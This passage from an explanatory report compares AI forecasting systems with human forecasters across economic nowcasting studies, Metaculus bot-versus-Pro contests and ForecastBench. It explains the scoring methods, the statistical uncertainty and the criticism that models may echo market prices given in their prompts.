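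Comparisons with human forecasters are fairer when models have up-to-date information. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models web search and had them nowcast 16 US indicators every hour until each official release, from December 2025 to May 2026. They compared the models with the median forecast from a panel that Bloomberg surveys in the last week before a release. These forecasts are made later and with more information than most SPF forecasts.

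Their main measure uses the stock market. Share prices react to the gap between a published figure and the Bloomberg median, so the researchers estimated from past data how much a surprise in each indicator moves prices. They then calculated the price change that each model's nowcast implied:

score = (C − M) / (C + M)

M is the sum of the squared differences between the actual price changes and those implied by the model's forecasts. C is the same sum for the Bloomberg median, which implies no price change. A model that copied the median would score 0, and a positive score means the model beat the median.

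GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie with the published forecasts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models scored below zero. Scores on this scale are small by design because prices also move for reasons other than surprises in the data. If surprises explained 10% of the price changes, even perfect nowcasts would score 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. Copying the published forecasts would also have produced a tie, but Zhao and colleagues found no evidence that the models had done this.

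The models did better than the Bloomberg median on production and housing, but worse on consumer prices. Two inflation measures and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. In a separate test based on prediction-market bets, both the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg median beat all four models on inflation. PaLM's advantage in the backtest has therefore not carried over to live inflation forecasts, though these studies used different models and benchmarks. Neither 2026 study scored its models against the SPF's median or individual members, so Hansen and colleagues' four surveys from 2024 remain the closest to such a test.

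Using the same model better may matter as much as using a newer one. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a team of copies, one of which did the research while another checked it independently. The single model scored −0.080 and the team +0.020. The single model's nowcasts were too far from the Bloomberg median. They implied surprises about 1.6 times as large as the real ones and got the direction right only 38% of the time. The team's implied surprises were less than half the size of the real ones, and their direction was right 54% of the time. Two months of releases is a short trial, but the result suggests that a model should stay close to a good human median unless it has strong evidence.

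## Live forecasting tournaments

Live tournaments collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as the live inflation tests did for a few indicators. Two larger projects cover hundreds of events in politics, business, science and sport. The forecasting site Metaculus has run contests between bots and a team of professional forecasters since 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Most questions in both projects are about the probability of an event. Metaculus also asks for quantities, such as next month's petrol price, and those results are the most relevant to numerical estimation.

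### The Metaculus contest

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest that ran from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. A typical bot searches for news, passes it to one or more language models and submits a forecast. Metaculus released a new question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes, so bot makers had little chance to step in.

Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chooses Pros for their record on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see what the Pros had said. The bots therefore had slightly fresher news but far less time.

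Metaculus then combined the ten Pros into one team and ten bots into another. It picked the bots by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get into the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

### How the head-to-head score works

The score depends only on how much probability each team gave to what actually happened:

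head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Zero means a tie, and a positive score means the bots did better. Metaculus lists a question from an earlier season about whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The Pros said 78% and the bots 20%, and he didn't go. The bots had given 80% to the correct answer and the Pros 22%, so the score is 100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.22), or +129. If he had gone, it would have been −136.

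On a numerical question, each team submits a curve that spreads probability over the possible values, and the score compares the heights of the two curves at the true value. One question asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which was $4.103 a gallon. Suppose one team submits a bell curve centred on $4.00 with a standard deviation of $0.10, and the other submits one centred on $4.10 with a standard deviation of $0.40. The second team's central guess is almost exactly right, but its curve is so wide that its height at $4.103 is only 1.0, compared with 2.3 for the first team. The first team wins by 86 points, before any rescaling by the site. If the price had been $4.30, the first team would have lost by 299 points.

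The score rewards a narrow forecast curve in the right place and heavily penalizes overconfidence. Unlike the continuous ranked probability score, it gives no credit for probability placed near the true value but not on it.

Metaculus combines a team's numerical forecasts by averaging the curves. If two members' curves have heights of 2 and 0.5 at the true value, the average has a height of 1.25. The natural logarithms of 2 and 0.5 average to zero, and the logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22, so the team scores 22 points more than its members do on average. A team never scores below its members' average, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Similarly, a crowd's squared error never exceeds its members' average squared error.

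Two features of the numerical questions can inflate bots' scores. When a quantity can only be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, a program can put all its probability on spikes at the whole numbers, which raises its curve at the true value without any extra knowledge. People draw their curves on a screen and can't easily do this. Metaculus converts such questions to a format with separate outcomes when it notices them. It also rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's permitted range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst numerical forecasts. The website also stops people from submitting forecasts that bad.

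### The bots' scores since 2024

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest score and repeats the earlier ones.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
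| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is calculated from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 would turn up by luck about 94% of the time. This is no evidence of a difference, but the bots could still be several points ahead or behind. The summer interval is wider than the spring one, even though the teams finished closer together, because scores varied more from question to question in the summer.

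The improvement since mid-2025 is much clearer. By Spring 2026 the score had risen by almost 19 points, about four times the standard error of the difference. The further change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

The apparent decline during 2025 partly reflects a change in the questions. According to Wilson and Bash, who work for Metaculus, the contests had only yes-or-no questions in 2024 and added numerical and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. In the second quarter, the bots did worst on the new types.

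| Question type | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numerical | −23.2 | +3.5 |

On yes-or-no questions, the bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in 2024 and −14.8 in mid-2025, but the intervals are wide enough that their performance may not have declined. By Spring 2026 they were close to the Pros on these questions and slightly ahead on the numerical ones.

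The lead on numerical questions is the most relevant result here, but it is uncertain. The Pros answered only 27 numerical questions, and the average of +3.5 seems to cover the 21 with continuous answers. Metaculus did not calculate a confidence interval for that average because the sample was small and the scores didn't follow a bell curve, and it warns against giving much weight to the comparison of question types.

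The score depends both on how close a team's central value was and on how suitable a width it chose for its forecast. If both teams' curves were bell-shaped and had the right width for their errors, a lead of 3.5 points would mean typical errors only a few per cent smaller, while the bots' 23.2-point deficit in 2025 would mean errors at least a quarter larger. The bots' numerical forecasts went from clearly worse than those of professionals to about the same in less than a year.

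In Spring 2026, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average score was nearly even because the bots tended to win by larger margins. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, a split as lopsided as 64 to 36 would occur only about once in a hundred contests. So the Pros were probably better on a typical question, and someone who needs one forecast and can tolerate an occasional bad miss might prefer them.

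### What the better bots had in common

Part of the gain came from better models. Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers after the spring contest, and the ten best-placed outside entrants who replied had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, nine of them GPT-5.4. Metaculus also ran its own simple bots, which used the same prompt with different models. Eight pairs of these bots differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and in every pair the bot with more reasoning scored higher. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with high reasoning and 4.6 without it.

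The software around the model matters more than it used to. The best simple bot finished second of 96 in mid-2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software helps a bot about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, but only when that model is already a leading one. Winning bots also used more sources of information, averaging about 1.7 compared with 1.0 for the others.

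The top bot in the spring, GreeneiBot2, ran several searches in parallel, read screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question, built curves for the numerical questions and combined several runs. No one has tested these steps separately, so it isn't clear which ones helped. But access to current information must explain much of the bot's success. Douven's GPT-5.4 had no access to news and lost clearly to the prediction market, whereas bots that used GPT-5.4 with search came close to the Pros.

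A bot can do a lot of research in its 90 minutes. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's program read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

### Individual forecasters and large teams of bots

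Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually by their total peer score on the shared questions. The peer score measures how much better a forecaster did on a question than the other participants. In Spring 2026, Pros took the top nine places, and the two best bots came 10th and 11th, just ahead of the last Pro. In Summer 2026, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

Ranking by total score favors forecasters who answer every question. In the spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, which would have put it fifth, but it came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The differences between individual forecasters are also small compared with the uncertainty. The top Pro averaged 25.3 points (interval 18.9 to 31.7), and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5 (interval 14.4 to 26.5).

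Single bots therefore trailed single Pros by more than the bot team trailed the Pro team. Pooling probably helps the bots more, because the Pros had already seen one another's forecasts before those forecasts were combined. In the spring data, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

Adding bots beyond the top ten made the team worse. In the spring, the team's score fell until it had about 50 members, then levelled off. In Summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Metaculus attributes the spring pattern to each additional bot being less skilled than the last.

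The way teams combine forecasts makes this worse. Suppose the ten best bots say that an event has a 90% chance and the other 264 say 80%. The median of all 274 is 80%, and the top ten have no influence on it. If the event happens, the large team scores about 12 points less than the top ten (100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) ≈ −12), which is about the size of the summer gap. On a numerical question, the top ten's curves would make up less than 4% of the average curve.

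Many of the weaker bots are also similar to one another. In the spring, Metaculus entered more than 60 bots with the same prompt, including 11 that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. Their errors are probably closely correlated, so pooling their forecasts cancels little of the error.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament whose participants are mostly human. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reports how its simple bots placed.

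| Cup | Place among all participants | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The two columns show that a high rank in such a tournament can be misleading. In Spring 2026, the bot finished in the top 3% of all participants but in the bottom half of the people who answered most of the questions, a group that included everyone who finished above it. A program that answers every question will beat most casual participants even if its forecasts are only fair.

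Specialist systems did much better. De Neufville reports that Preseen's system came third in the Spring 2026 cup, and that on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. He reasonably compares these results to exhibition matches. Several companies and many hobbyists enter bots, and the best of a large field will always look strong partly through luck. Places also depend on which humans choose to take part, whereas the Pros are a fixed team of known quality.

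### ForecastBench and its two kinds of questions

ForecastBench asks 500 questions in each round, half of them dataset questions and half market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from published series, such as economic statistics, share prices, records of armed conflict and Wikipedia data. The market questions come from prediction and forecasting sites, including Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. Both kinds ask for a probability. A dataset question might ask whether a share price will be higher in a month than it is now. A forecaster needs some idea of how far the price could move to answer well, but a reply of 55% doesn't include the size of the move, so even the dataset questions test numerical estimation only indirectly.

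The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. Later AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each score for question difficulty.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind ranked next.

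AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions, which shows results about ten days after an entry arrives, compared with 50 days for the main leaderboard. Cassi AI's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions suit a program that can look up a lot of data quickly.

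"Indistinguishable" refers to a bootstrap test over the questions. The test estimates how often chance alone would put the superforecasters as far ahead as they were if they and the system were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of a real difference.

The p-value of 0.14 for Google DeepMind's system means that the superforecasters led it by about one standard error, so the best guess is that they were still a little better. Cassi AI's overall score, with a p-value of 0.41, was much closer to theirs. Neither result proves equality, and neither did the 2023 study of 12 models, which had only 31 questions. The institute notes that the intervals overlap a great deal and that the results fit parity better than a lead for the AI systems.

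### A human benchmark from 2024

The oldest criticism of ForecastBench is that it compares steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the superforecasters in the benchmark worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Teams did better than individuals in randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme where the term superforecaster originated. The 2024 superforecaster median may therefore understate how well the same people forecast under their normal working conditions.

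Comparing forecasts made on different questions is also risky. Some superforecasters in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* object that each statistical adjustment adds uncertainty and that AI developers can enter many times.

On market questions, the adjustment is simple enough to check. It subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's own. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that have since been settled, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003 (lower is better), so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute then converts this into an index:

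index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

where C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of 423,396 forecasts, gives C as 0.0769 in August 2026. For the superforecasters, the part under the square root is 0.0596 and the index is 75.6.

The index changes whenever C does. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because later questions were harder for the market. Cassi AI's August index of 76.6 was above the superforecasters' August index but below their April one. Comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion, and it is much safer to compare scores from the same date.

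Even then, the adjustment assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on hard and easy questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. But the superforecasters happened not to gain from this on the questions they answered, and correcting for the difference changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The frozen benchmark is therefore a less serious problem on market questions than it first appears. This result doesn't apply to dataset questions, because they have no market price to subtract.

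Comparing the bots with the Metaculus Pros addresses part of the objection better than any adjustment could. The Pros forecast the same questions as the bots over the same days, and they discuss their forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead over the bots as evidence that people were still ahead. In September, Metaculus published the Spring 2026 results, which show almost no lead.

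### One model against a group's median

A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier post about ForecastBench, objected that the post compared a single language model with the median of a group of superforecasters, which gave only the humans the benefit of averaging.

The objection is right about single models, so a tie with the median understates how well a model did. It applies less to Cassi AI, whose system already combines several models. A tie between that system and the superforecasters' median compares two crowds, though the human crowd consisted of independent experts and the models probably share many errors. Metaculus compares both teams and individuals. In Spring 2026, the teams were almost even, but nearly all the Pros beat every bot individually, so the Pros' advantage matters more to a user who can afford only one forecaster than to one who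 can afford ten.

### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A model can therefore score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and criticizes the institute's July announcement for not mentioning this.

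Dominus calculated what copying would score.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the price in the prompt, the baseline models did hardly better than a forecaster who answered 50% every time. With it, they did much better, but they would have done better still by submitting the price unchanged. By Dominus's count, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no higher than a forecaster who copied the price.

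Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters both beat the market price in a second test by Dominus. This test compares 527 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which is harder to beat than the price forecasters received because it reflects ten more days of news. Cassi AI's system was better than the price by 0.022 in Brier score (interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters by 0.017 (interval 0.002 to 0.035), while 442 entries were significantly worse. Dominus describes this as a test against the price that forecasters received, but both leads over that older price would be about 0.008 larger.

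Neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests run. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark has used as its reference since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi AI, which the institute named because it was already at the top of the leaderboard. Among hundreds of entries, the leader has probably benefited from luck as well as skill. The gap between Cassi AI and the superforecasters is also only 0.005, about a seventh of the width of either interval.

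A high correlation with market prices doesn't prove copying, either, because about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would agree with the market on those. The superforecasters had the prices too, and some of their written explanations refer to them. But a system that mostly repeats the price will be much less useful on questions that have no market, which include nearly every question about the cost of a device or the weight of a meal. The baseline models' score of 51.5 without a price suggests this problem, though those models had no search tools or other help.

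Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system's forecasts were only as accurate as the market's, and its explanations referred to market-based trackers. Superforecasters beat the market on the same decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s (percent) and the AI system started below 90%. The difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the market was tiny on that question, since a market forecast of 92% would have a Brier score of 0.0064, against zero for the superforecasters.

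The US Senate elections in November 2026 provided a more substantial test of people against market prices. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket's prices the day before the vote. The scores assume a result in one race that was still undecided, and the opposite result would have increased the superforecasters' lead. The lead of 0.015 is close to the 0.017 from 2024, which suggests that the old benchmark still describes these forecasters fairly well. However, forecast errors tend to be correlated across races in the same election. No AI system took part, so the comparison can't show whether Cassi AI's system would have done as well.

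Good Judgment also argues that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A program can answer that from climate records. So a lead on market questions doesn't by itself prove better judgement about unprecedented events. This matters less for numerical estimates, since most of them depend on finding the right records and applying them properly.

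### The promised numerical questions

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute promised to add a new round of superforecasters' predictions, updated dataset questions and quantile questions in the autumn. A quantile question asks for values instead of a probability. For example, a forecaster might have to give the inflation rates that next year's figure has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. The middle answer is a point estimate and the outer two form an 80% range, so the answers would show both how close each forecaster came and how well it estimated its own uncertainty.

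Neither the new superforecaster round nor the quantile questions seem to have appeared by early December 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a 19 November essay that draws on conversations with people at the institute, still cites the July post as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus and ForecastBench results support "equal", but the leads behind "beat" are small and could be due to chance.

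Alexander also writes that AI systems probably still trail superforecasters on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement, and the institute is preparing a new test. Many practical estimates are conditional, such as what a device would cost if the workshop switched to a cheaper motor, but the tournaments so far have hardly tested them.
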